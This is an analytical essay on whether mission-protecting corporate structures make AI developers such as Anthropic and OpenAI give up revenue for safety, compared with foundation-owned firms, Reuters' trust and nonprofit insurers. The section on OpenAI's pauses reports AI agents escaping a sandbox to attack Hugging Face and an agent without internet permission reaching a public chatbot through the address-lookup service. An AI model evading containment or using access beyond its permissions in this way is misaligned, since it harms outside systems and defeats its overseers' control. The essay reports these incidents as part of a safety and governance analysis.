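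Safe Superintelligence still needs investors, who valued it at $32 billion by April 2025. They included Alphabet and Nvidia, which also sell computing power or chips. Investors who pay that much for a company without revenue presumably expect an enormous return eventually. The company had released no model by the end of 2025, and Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that November that its plan to wait before releasing one might change. The founders' announcement described no trust or nonprofit that could hold them to that plan.

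Thinking Machines, a PBC founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in 2025. Its first product, Tinker, let customers adapt openly available models that other organisations had trained. The Information reported that Murati's vote on the board outweighs those of all the other directors combined. She could refuse a dangerous launch over their objections, but the mission would then depend on her, much as Anthropic's depends on its founders. Controlling the board also doesn't prevent scarce researchers from leaving, and two of her co-founders returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

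### Nonprofits that build models

Ai2 and EleutherAI pass more of the tests. Both are charities without shareholders, so nobody can demand a return, and a state attorney general can act if their directors misuse charitable assets. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, founded Ai2 in 2014 and paid for most of its early work. EleutherAI started on the chat service Discord in 2020 and became a nonprofit in 2023, with support from donors including AI companies.

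Ai2 also has public money. In August 2025, the federal National Science Foundation awarded $75 million for a project led by Ai2 to build open models for science, and Nvidia contributed $77 million. The total of $152 million was meant to last five years. Anthropic's commitments for the twelve months after September 2026 come to $70.7 billion, which is $152 million about every 19 hours. Ai2 also depends partly on Nvidia, which supplies most of the industry's chips.

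In November 2025, Ai2 released Olmo 3, a family of language models, along with the training data and code. Most companies that offer "open" models publish only the finished weights, the numbers that training produces. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion of them and learned from about 6 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A common rule of thumb multiplies the two figures by six to estimate training compute:

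6 × 32 billion × 6 trillion ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations

The research group Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, more than 400 times as many as training Ai2's Olmo 3. Ai2 compared Olmo 3 mainly with open models of similar size, not with the best commercial ones. In January 2026, Ai2 released a family of open coding agents, which were also small.

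EleutherAI works on an even smaller scale. In June 2025 it released the Common Pile, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. It also released two models trained on the collection, each with 7 billion parameters, to show that such text was good enough for training. By the same rule, the larger training run took about 8 × 10²² operations, roughly one six-thousandth as many as Grok 4's.

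EleutherAI's safety research may matter more than its models. In *Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025, researchers from EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute removed text about dangerous biology from models' training data. The resulting models had little knowledge of the subject, and the researchers found it hard to add that knowledge through further training. The method could be useful to companies that release their models' weights, because they cannot withdraw a model once others have copied it. But EleutherAI can only publish the method and cannot make companies adopt it.

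### Who decides how frontier models are built?

Nonprofit evaluators such as METR, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, are in a similar position to Ai2. They can warn a developer and inform the public, but they have no vote on whether a model is launched. The claim that no American AI organisation has a structure tied to humanity's interest is probably wrong if it includes charities such as these, but it is much stronger if it covers only frontier developers.

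The nonprofits' good results are also partly due to their small size. They can live on gifts and grants because they do not buy tens of billions of dollars of computing power. OpenAI could once do the same, but its structure changed when its costs grew. Nobody knows whether Ai2's board would resist similar pressure, because nobody has offered it frontier-scale money in exchange for influence.

Charitable status doesn't guarantee caution either. Ai2 and EleutherAI see openness as a public good. It lets outsiders study their models and makes science less dependent on a few companies. If either built a model that could help attackers, its directors would have to weigh openness against the risk of a release they could not reverse. They would have no shareholders to please, but they could still make the wrong choice for reasons they sincerely believed in.

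## Have these structures ever made a developer give up money for safety?

Unlike the small nonprofits, Anthropic and OpenAI both had to choose between safety and revenue in 2026. Their choices test the critics' claim that companies give up safeguards when keeping them costs enough money. Careful managers at an ordinary company might also have put safety first, so a legal structure deserves credit only if someone used a power, or obeyed a duty, that an ordinary company lacks.

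### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic took its greatest known risk for a principle in a dispute with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from a court opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but still prohibited using its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused two days later. In March Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

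The contract was worth $200 million, according to 3DTested's *Claude won't be allowed to engage in mass surveillance*. That is about one day's revenue at the rate Anthropic had reached by the third quarter. But Anthropic risked losing much more. TechRadar reported that Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to comply by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. He had also implied that anyone who did business with the military would have to stop doing business with Anthropic, which could have cut it off from suppliers such as Amazon and Google. Anthropic replied that he had no legal authority for so broad a ban, but it could not be sure that the courts would agree.

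Amodei announced the refusal himself, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede". No public evidence shows that the trustees, or the directors they had elected, made him refuse. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that the dispute may have renewed attention to Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation (PBC). That status would have protected the directors if a shareholder had sued over the lost business. The board of an ordinary company could probably have refused too, by arguing that the uses in question would damage its reputation. Google, an ordinary company, accepted a similar term in April. Corporate structure could explain the contrast, but so could a difference between the two companies' leaders, equally well.

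Courts have since disagreed about whether the government may punish such a refusal. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the main designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a security risk. It accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was part of the danger, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

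On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he had skipped the notice Congress required. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

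The critics focus mainly on pressure from investors, suppliers and staff, but here it came from a government customer. Although trustees and special classes of share can stop investors from replacing a board that refuses a demand, they cannot protect the company from a government that punishes it for refusing.

### A model that Anthropic held back

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, the first model it publicly judged too risky for general release, and gave access only to selected organisations. It released a model of the same class to the public about two months later, on 9 June (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*).

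Trustees reportedly encouraged the limited release, which makes this the only case in which Anthropic's trust appears to have played any part. But any respected outsider could have given the same advice. The trustees' distinctive power is to replace directors, and nobody has reported that they threatened to use it. Outsiders do not know whether managers already favoured a limited release, so they cannot tell whether the trustees changed the decision or endorsed it.

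The company also had commercial reasons to wait. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, calls the decision unusual for a company preparing to list, but one that could pay off in the long run. Banks and insurers buy from Anthropic partly because they trust it, and a disaster caused by Mythos would have driven them away. Investors also learned from the announcement that Anthropic had built an exceptionally powerful model. Anthropic may therefore have lost little or no money overall by forgoing two months of sales to the general public.

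### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. In July, AI agents it was testing broke out of their sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep them off the internet, and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI also found evidence that its next model, Astra, might meet the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model at that level, given the right tools, can discover unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

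OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. The company described "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no dollar figure. Its new monitoring is a continuing expense, which OpenAI estimated at about 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use.

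The new safeguards failed within weeks. On 20 September an agent without permission to use the internet found that it could reach a public chatbot through the service that translates web addresses into numbers. OpenAI again stopped running its most capable models while it closed the gap (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*). The pause lasted until 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. During the pause, OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

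These pauses were real sacrifices, though far smaller than a delay that costs a fifth of annual revenue. Together they lasted less than four weeks, and they stopped research rather than sales. OpenAI launched Astra between them. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that demand left OpenAI so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A company in that position loses less than usual by training fewer models, because it can use the computers to serve paying customers.

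OpenAI's legal structure may have contributed to the pauses. Since October 2025, its directors have had to ignore shareholders' financial interests when they decide safety questions, and the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can halt a release. But in its August announcement, OpenAI describes decisions by its safety, security and research teams, and doesn't mention the rule or the committee. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders make such decisions and the committee oversees them. The structure may therefore have worked as intended, or OpenAI may have paused without anyone needing to use it.

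OpenAI had other reasons to stop. Its agents had broken into another company's systems, and lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow down (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Several senior safety staff had left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would leave without a pause (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). If he is right, employees who are hard to replace used their leverage in favour of caution. The theory of amoral drift treats staff who hold shares mainly as a force for profit, so this is some evidence against its simplest version.

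Anthropic did not pause that summer. Four days before OpenAI announced its first pause, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require one if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Its models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, although Axios notes that they had not escaped, because someone had given them internet access by mistake. Anthropic may simply have faced a smaller problem. Still, it kept going while OpenAI paused, even though its trustees are more independent of management, which counts against predicting restraint from a company's structure.

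### Promises that the companies rewrote

Both companies also changed their rules for when to stop development. Such rules matter because a company can adopt them before it knows how much following them will cost. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the evaluator METR, lists commitments to halt development among the elements that companies' policies share.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing training if a model's abilities crossed certain thresholds before adequate safeguards were ready. In February 2026, Anthropic removed the promise that it would pause regardless of what its rivals did. *Longitudinal review*, an anonymous and hostile assessment of the company, reports that the new version changes important safety objectives from hard commitments to public goals.

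Anthropic said that parts of its earlier theory of how the policy would bring about change had not worked. The revision rests on the same argument Amodei makes for staying at the frontier, that a company that stops alone leaves the most dangerous models to others. But a developer that will stop only when others do has no duty to stop first. Anthropic also has a commercial reason not to stop alone. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, its core business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals without it. A long pause taken alone would endanger that plan.

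The structure did not prevent the change. The policy was never part of Anthropic's charter, so the company could revise it without a shareholder vote. Under earlier versions, the board was to approve changes in consultation with the Trust, so the trustees presumably had a chance to object. They may have agreed with the company's reasoning. If they did, the episode shows that a trust offers little protection when its members and the managers share a view of competition.

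OpenAI's record on its own policy is more mixed. Its 2025 framework forbids releasing models with "High" capability until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and requires safeguards during development for "Critical" ones. But it lets OpenAI adjust these requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical.

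OpenAI began to rewrite its rules in the same month that it first found that a model might meet their highest threshold. The changes it announced were stricter than what they replaced, although the timing is what critics would expect of a captured company. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and it extended that monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. But OpenAI's leaders decide what counts as sufficient, and they can make the next revision looser.

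Lobbying is another way to weaken a commitment. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), by the technology site The Next Web, reports that safety advocates considered Anthropic's bill weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

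A company may support a weaker bill because it thinks a stronger one cannot pass, so the draft alone does not prove bad faith. But Amodei has publicly said that states should remain free to go further than federal law in most areas, and neither the Trust nor the PBC form obliges Anthropic to lobby for what he recommends.

### Do safety grades follow structure?

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index tries to compare companies more systematically. For the edition of December 2025, eight outside experts graded eight developers on 35 indicators in six areas, which included risk assessment, current harms, safety policies and governance. They used public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire. The five American companies received these grades:

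| Company | Overall grade | Body with a public mission that chooses most directors |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | No |
| xAI | D | No |
| Meta | D | No |

The two companies with such a body came first and second in the index. But Google DeepMind scored much closer to them than to Meta, although Google and Meta are both ordinary companies controlled by their founders. DeepMind's founders worried about AI safety long before Google bought it, so its culture may explain its score better than its legal form does. Because the index counts corporate structure as part of governance, an unusual structure also raises a company's grade a little, even if it never changes a decision.

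No company scored above a D on existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of AI far more capable than today's. Corporate structure therefore made the least difference to the danger that critics fear most. The grades also predate the events of 2026, and they measure policies and disclosure better than what a company would do if safety cost it $10 billion.

### Why so few companies cannot settle the question

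Even if the two companies with a mission-bearing body got the top two grades among the five, that would prove little about the effect of structure. If grades had nothing to do with structure, those two would still come top one time in ten, because there are ten possible pairs among five companies. The companies also differ in their founders, customers, age and wealth, and nobody can hold these constant. Most importantly, founders choose the structure, and those who already care about safety are more likely to set up a trust. They might have behaved just as carefully without one.

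Following one company over time avoids some of these problems but raises others. In February 2026, Anthropic defied the Pentagon without other developers beside it, and it also dropped its promise to pause even if other developers did not. Its structure was the same in both cases, so structure cannot explain why it held firm in one and retreated in the other. OpenAI changed its structure in October 2025, but its pauses followed break-ins by its own agents, and it had never faced a comparable emergency under the old structure.

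Ordinary benefit corporations are more numerous, but researchers have learned more about their reporting and funding than about their conduct. In *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015), the law professor J. Haskell Murray found that fewer than one in ten early benefit corporations complied with their reporting duties. In *The Future or Fancy?* (2021), Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon examined nearly 300 PBCs with venture capital and found that conventional, profit-seeking funds were willing to invest in them.

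Neither study measured how a company's behaviour changed after it adopted the form, so neither gives an effect size that could be applied to AI developers. Murray's result does weaken the hope that companies will obey a reporting duty without outside enforcement. The investors' willingness may mean that they accept lower profits or that they expect the form to make no difference. A better study would track pollution, injuries or product recalls at companies that converted and at similar companies that did not. It would still have to separate the effect of the legal form from that of the leaders who chose it.

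### Structure, conviction or self-interest?

If these structures restrain developers, a trustee, nonprofit director or judge should at some point force a costly decision on managers who oppose it. None of the 2026 cases shows this. The nearest example is still OpenAI's dismissal of its chief executive in 2023, which did not concern a dangerous model and was reversed by the company within days. A structure might also restrain managers without an open conflict, because those who know that directors could overrule them may choose caution first. Outsiders would need board minutes or testimony to detect that.

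Conviction explains the Pentagon dispute best. Amodei's refusal may have helped Anthropic recruit, but it also drew threats that no prudent manager would invite for publicity. Anthropic insisted afterwards that its only concerns were the two exceptions, and that operational decisions belong to the military. This narrow position looks more like a principle than a general attempt to control its customer. Conviction can also lead to less restraint, as it may have when Anthropic's leaders decided that a unilateral pause would not make the world safer.

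Self-interest explains OpenAI's pauses at least as well as conviction does. Altman had told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down, according to *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026), and he may well have meant it. But a company whose agents had attacked outsiders could also expect lawsuits, resignations and new laws if it carried on as before. Some legal duties already apply, and OpenAI has published a separate governance framework to show how its practices match California's transparency law for frontier AI and the European Union's code for general-purpose models. Such rules also apply to ordinary companies, so nonprofit control does not explain the restraint they produce.

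The evidence so far neither proves nor refutes the critics' claim about cost. Anthropic gave up a $200 million contract and accepted a larger but uncertain risk, and OpenAI gave up several weeks of training. No developer is known to have given up anything close to a fifth of its annual revenue. The promise that could have cost that much was Anthropic's commitment to stop training even if its rivals continued, but the company withdrew the commitment before having to choose whether to keep it.

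## How have other companies protected a mission from their investors?

Neither OpenAI's structure nor Anthropic's has yet outlasted the company's founders, but Carlsberg's has. J.C. Jacobsen, who started the Danish brewery in 1847, left it to a foundation when he died in 1887, and that foundation still controls it. Older companies like Carlsberg can show which protections survive new leaders, a stock market listing or a tempting offer.

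### Foundations that own companies

A foundation-owned company is controlled by a nonprofit foundation that has no owners of its own. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) reports that such foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies. The founder usually gives the foundation a controlling stake late in life and, under Danish law, cannot take it back. A typical charter requires the foundation to keep the company going first and to support charity with what is left over.

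Most foundation boards choose their own new members, as Anthropic's trustees do. The Carlsberg Foundation's charter instead requires the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters to elect all five directors from among the Academy's members and to approve their pay. The Academy has some stake in the foundation, because the foundation funds research and houses the Academy free of charge, but it has no reason to protect the brewery's managers.

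At the German engineering company Bosch, a charitable foundation owns about 94% of the capital but has no votes, while a separate trust company holds 93% of the votes and almost no capital. The Carl Zeiss Foundation owns all of the German optics company Zeiss, and its statute forbids it to sell. The science ministers of two German states oversee the foundation.

Denmark supervises foundations lightly. Officials check that a foundation obeys the law and its charter, but they can't overrule business decisions, and they can replace directors only for gross violations. Private citizens generally have no standing to sue. The Carlsberg Foundation's charter is hard to change, though, because its directors must propose the change unanimously, and both the Academy and the state supervisor must approve it.

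Carlsberg has nevertheless changed its charter several times to raise money. Carlsberg Foundation's *Ownership of Carlsberg A/S* (2024) explains that from 1970 the foundation had to own at least 51% of the capital. In 2007 it lowered that minimum to just over 25%, which allowed Carlsberg to issue new shares and, with Heineken, buy the brewer Scottish & Newcastle. In 2013 it removed the minimum. The foundation must still hold 51% of the votes, which it can do with much less of the capital because its shares carry extra votes.

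The drugmaker Novo Nordisk works the same way. Its foundation holds all the A shares, which carry ten times as many votes as the listed B shares. The A shares make up about 24% of the capital, and the foundation owns roughly another 4% in B shares:

(24 × 10 + 4) ÷ (24 × 10 + 76) ≈ 77% of the votes

In autumn 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation used those votes. Sales of the company's obesity drug had slowed, and the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, thought the company's board had reacted too slowly in the United States. Seven directors, including the chair, stepped down on 14 November (Novo Nordisk, 2025), and Sørensen took over as chair. Some investors protested (BNN Bloomberg, 2025), but they could not stop him.

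A foundation with 28% of the capital can therefore replace a board within weeks, even at one of Europe's most valuable companies. But the foundation acted to restore sales, and it made its own chair the company's chair too, which left him supervising himself. Kongskov (2026), in *Carlsberg-ejers forperson om Rebiens træk*, reports that Majken Schultz, who chairs the Carlsberg Foundation, saw the affair as confirming that her foundation should go the opposite way. All five of its directors used to join the brewery's board by custom, but since 2023 only two have.

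### The evidence from Denmark

*Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (Thomsen, 1996) examined the 300 largest Danish companies from 1982 to 1992 and found that the foundation-owned ones did slightly better than the rest. Later studies mostly found similar profitability, with earnings that varied less from year to year. These findings contradict standard economic theory, which predicts that foundation-owned companies will do badly because outsiders can't remove the foundation's directors and the directors earn nothing extra from higher profits.

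Hansmann and Thomsen warn that these comparisons may overstate how well foundation-owned companies perform. Foreign buyers often take over the most profitable ordinary companies, which then disappear from the Danish figures. Foundation-owned companies may also be so short of capital that they invest only in their best projects, which raises their average return but not their total profit.

Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*, compared 394 foundation-owned companies with about 50,000 others between 2003 and 2012. They estimated that a foundation-owned company had a 30% chance of lasting more than 40 years, against 10% for the others.

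Part of that gap comes from selection. Founders often set up the foundation some 30 years after they start the company, so companies that failed young never had the chance to become foundation-owned. The researchers also compared only companies that had reached the age of 30. By 60, about 80% of the ordinary companies had disappeared, compared with 30% of the foundation-owned ones. This comparison excludes the early failures, but founders may still choose a foundation because their company is already stable and can pay for its own growth.

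The evidence that foundation-owned companies take a longer view is weaker, and lies mainly in their cautious finances. They borrow less, with shareholders' money covering 52% of their assets on average, compared with 42% at other companies. But they scored only slightly higher on an index of long-term behaviour that runs from 0 to 1, with 0.48 against 0.46. Among large companies, they scored lower than the others on the part of the index that covers investment.

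Hansmann and Thomsen asked how much distance a foundation should keep from its company, a question closer to the concerns about OpenAI. They studied 110 Danish companies from 2003 to 2008 and gave each one a point for every feature that separated it from its foundation, such as separate offices, outside shareholders and few shared directors. Each extra point was associated with a return on assets about 1.1 percentage points higher, against an average of 5%. Companies that shared no more than two directors with their foundation earned 6.4%, compared with 3.8% for the rest.

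To test whether profitable companies just find it easier to afford separate boards and offices, the researchers scored 84 of the companies on their structure in 1998. A high score predicted higher profits a decade later, but high profits in 1998 did not predict a high score later. This makes it more likely that distance helps, although too few companies changed their structure during the study to confirm it by comparing the same company before and after.

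Some overlap between the two boards also seems useful. Returns at the Danish companies were highest where up to a quarter of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, and below average where none did. The overlap is about 80% at OpenAI and zero at Anthropic. By the Danish pattern, OpenAI's foundation has far too much overlap with its company's board and Anthropic's trust may have slightly too little, though only 7% of the Danish companies had none.

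A foundation doesn't guarantee good management. After 1988, Denmark let savings associations become listed banks under foundations, and the law required most of each foundation's directors to sit on the bank's board. Of 17 that converted, six survived to 2009. Parliament repealed the requirement in 2011. A research review, *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), concludes that the model is financially sustainable but needs "a climate of good governance that cannot be taken for granted".

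All these studies measure profit, finance and survival. Those are fair tests of a Danish foundation, whose first duty is usually to preserve its company, but an AI developer might have to shrink or give up its lead to serve humanity's interest. A foundation also doesn't automatically protect outsiders. Bosch, for example, supplied engine-control software that Volkswagen used to cheat on emissions tests, and in 2019 German prosecutors fined Bosch €90 million for failing to supervise its staff properly.

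### One share to protect the news

The news agency Reuters had a narrower purpose to protect. According to the Thomson Reuters Founders Share Company (2018), the British newspapers that owned Reuters in 1941 feared wartime censorship and propaganda, and signed an agreement that no single "interest, group or faction" should dominate the agency and that its news should stay free from bias.

Reuters' owners wanted to sell shares to the public in 1984, but a contract among newspapers would not bind outside shareholders. They created a separate company, run by trustees, and gave it one "founders share". Like the golden shares that governments hold, this share let the trustees veto certain changes to Reuters' constitution and stop anyone from owning more than 15% of Reuters. An investor that went over the limit would lose the votes on its holding until the board sold the excess. Several would-be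 buyers tested the limit, and the trustees refused to relax it.

The trustees did relax the rule for Thomson, a Canadian information company that offered to buy Reuters in 2007. The deal would give the Thomson family's investment company, Woodbridge, a majority of the combined group, which the first principle forbade. The trustees agreed because they trusted the family's record as a newspaper owner and thought the merger would make Reuters financially secure. In return, Woodbridge promised to vote in support of the principles and not to pass its shares to anyone who rejected them. If its stake falls to 35% or less, the old limits come back.

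The family has controlled the group ever since. In 2013 the principles still stated that Thomson Reuters should never pass into the hands of any one interest. In The Baron's *Trust Principles chief* (2013), the trustees' chairman said the trustees would step in if the family tried to sell the newsroom.

In 2018 Thomson Reuters sold 55% of its financial data business, which had long paid for much of the news, to a group led by the private equity firm Blackstone. The Baron's *Trust Principles* (2018) reported that the trustees had agreed to change the principles for the deal. The first principle now covers only Reuters, the news service. In exchange, the data business agreed to buy news from Reuters for 30 years, paying at least $325 million a year, and Thomson Reuters may not sell the news service without the trustees' consent.

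The founders share kept hostile buyers out for more than two decades but did not keep Reuters independent of a single owner. The trustees' choice in 2008 seems more like a sensible trade, which gave up a rule about shareholdings and kept the newsroom's freedom, than a betrayal of the principle, because they obtained enforceable promises and later a secure income for the news service. Still, they could waive their central rule when a buyer offered enough, and an AI company's trustees might face a similar offer.

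Thomson Reuters' current *Deed of Mutual Covenant* (2021) also binds the group by contract to British and Australian press bodies. The chairman of the committee that picks the trustees appoints two of its members after consulting the European Court of Human Rights. The trustees' day-to-day powers are still modest. They need to meet only twice a year, and their chairman said in The Baron's *Trust Principles 'alive and well and kicking'* (2014) that they do not judge complaints about coverage.

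### Patagonia and Hershey

American founders can't easily copy the Danish model. Since 1969, tax law has barred private foundations from owning more than 20% of the voting shares in a business. In 2022 Yvon Chouinard, the founder of the outdoor clothing company Patagonia, and his family avoided this limit by splitting the company's shares. They put all the voting shares, 2% of the total, into a purpose trust and gave the other 98% to the Holdfast Collective, an environmental nonprofit of a type the rule does not cover. The trust approves Patagonia's directors and any change to its charter, and the nonprofit receives the profits the company does not reinvest, which Patagonia expected to be about $100 million a year.

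Patagonia's trust is in a stronger position than Anthropic's, whose Class T share does not count in the general vote. Patagonia also has no outside investors who could object. But the Chouinard family is still involved and guides the trust with its advisers, so the structure has not yet been tested under new leaders. It has also not been tested by a need for capital, since Patagonia was worth about $3 billion and paid for its own growth.

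Milton Hershey, the chocolate maker, gave the Hershey Trust control of his company to pay for a school for poor children, and in 2002 the trust held about 77% of the votes. That July its trustees announced that they might sell the company, because they had most of the school's money in it. The chewing gum maker Wrigley offered about $12.5 billion. Workers and residents in Hershey, Pennsylvania, feared for their jobs. The state's attorney general, Mike Fisher, asked a court to stop the sale and won a temporary order. In September the trustees dropped the plan to sell.

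Fisher succeeded even though the trustees, the likely buyer and most investors stood to gain from a sale, which shows how much power an outside enforcer can have. But the trust existed to serve the children, and Fisher, who was running for governor, mainly defended the town. The law professors Robert Sitkoff and Jonathan Klick estimated from share prices that blocking the sale cost the trust about $850 million. Hansmann and Thomsen reply that this estimate relies on a single event, and that Hershey's shares beat both its industry and the wider market over the surrounding four years. Either way, an elected official enforced the purpose that mattered to voters, and California's attorney general could do the same with OpenAI.

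### Ben & Jerry's and the health insurers

The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's tried to protect its mission by contract. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought it for $326 million in 2000, the merger agreement created an independent board to protect its social mission and brand integrity. The board chose most of its own members. Unilever controlled finance and operations and appointed the chief executive.

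The two sides accepted this division for about twenty years, while Ben & Jerry's campaigned on climate change and racial justice. In 2021 the company announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever responded in 2022 by selling the Israeli business to a local licensee, who continued selling there. The board sued, failed to get an emergency order and settled that December, leaving the deal in place. In new litigation that began in 2024, the board accused Unilever of silencing its statements on Gaza and then of removing the chief executive over the brand's activism. Unilever denied breaking the agreement.

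In December 2025, Unilever separated its ice cream brands into a new listed company, Magnum. That month Magnum introduced rules, including a nine-year limit on board service, that made Anuradha Mittal, the chair of Ben & Jerry's independent board, ineligible to serve. The board had lasted 25 years under Unilever but was soon in conflict with Magnum over who could sit on it.

The agreement had two main weaknesses. The board had no votes in the parent company and no money of its own, so its only recourse was to sue after Unilever had acted. The agreement also divided responsibility between social mission and operations, although a decision about where to sell ice cream involves both. Releasing an AI model would raise the same problem, because managers would call the launch date an operational matter and a safety board would call it part of the mission.

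America's nonprofit health insurers lost their missions in a different way. The Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans began in the 1930s to make hospital care affordable, and many accepted people whom commercial insurers refused. By the 1990s, managers of several plans were arguing that their plans needed investors' money to compete, much as OpenAI later did. In 1994 the plans' national association allowed its members to become for-profit companies.

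Blue Cross of California had moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, and at first offered little to charity in return. State officials insisted that the value built up under nonprofit status belonged to the public, and the 1996 conversion gave more than $3 billion to two new health foundations. The foundations could use the money to fund clinics, but they had no lasting control over WellPoint, which answered to its shareholders about premiums.

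The economist Leemore Dafny studied conversions of Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans to for-profit status in 11 states and found that premiums rose afterwards where the converting plan had a large market share. The same organisations, with much the same staff and customers, used their market power more once they had shareholders. This is better evidence that legal form matters than any available for AI companies, though it concerns prices and not safety.

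The nonprofit insurer CareFirst planned to become for-profit and sell itself to WellPoint for $1.37 billion, but Maryland's insurance commissioner rejected the plan in 2003 and CareFirst remained a nonprofit. The commissioner criticised its directors for neglecting their public mission and for approving large bonuses for executives who stood to gain from the sale.

### Which protections held, and which AI developers have them

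The protections that held best let an outsider block a decision before it took effect. Maryland's commissioner could refuse CareFirst's plan, and Carlsberg cannot change its charter without approval from the Academy and the state supervisor. Among AI developers, OpenAI comes closest to this because two attorneys general oversee it, though California's has no veto. According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic's original agreement let trustees request any information they reasonably needed for their task, which would help them notice a danger. The public cannot enforce Anthropic's trust, but the company could follow Reuters's example by signing a contract that lets universities or a scientific academy enforce it.

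A promise also protects a mission better if anyone can see when the company has broken it. It takes no expert judgement to tell whether the Carlsberg Foundation has 51% of the votes, or whether Thomson Reuters has sold its newsroom. "Social mission" was much easier to dispute, and the "long-term benefit of humanity" is broader still. OpenAI's mission-only rule for safety decisions is narrower but also hard to check from outside. A promise not to release a model until a named outside body has tested it would be easy to check, though it would miss some dangers.

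AI developers differ most from these older companies in how they are funded. Reuters has its 30-year contract, and Thomsen and colleagues think foundation ownership suits companies that can pay for much of their own expansion. Google and Meta fit that description better than the two AI developers with a mission to protect.

Carlsberg's 2008 share issue, one of the largest in Danish history, raised about $6 billion. Anthropic raised about 18 times as much, $107 billion, in its listing and the accompanying private sale. In both cases investors bought shares that gave them little or no say, so a company that needs capital does not necessarily have to give up voting control. But Carlsberg, unlike Anthropic, did not owe hundreds of billions of dollars to suppliers who also owned its shares. It could also grow slowly, because a brewery that falls behind a rival for a few years can still sell its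 beer, whereas an AI developer that grew only as fast as its profits allowed might soon lose its place at the frontier.

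## How have governments built public institutions for costly or dangerous technology?

Carlsberg could wait for its profits to pay for growth. In the twentieth century, governments took on technologies that were too urgent to wait for profits, too expensive for one company or country, or too dangerous to leave to the market. The five institutions below did so in very different ways. Two of them, Urenco and the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), enriched uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that splits most easily. Reactor fuel usually contains 3% to 5% of this isotope and weapons material over 90%, but the same technology can produce both, so enrichment, like AI, is both a commercial product and a danger.

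| | US national laboratories | CERN | Comsat and Intelsat | Urenco | USEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding problem | A wartime weapon that needed scarce scientists | Accelerators too costly for one European country | A global satellite network too risky for one company | Europe's need for its own nuclear fuel | A federal business selling to private utilities |
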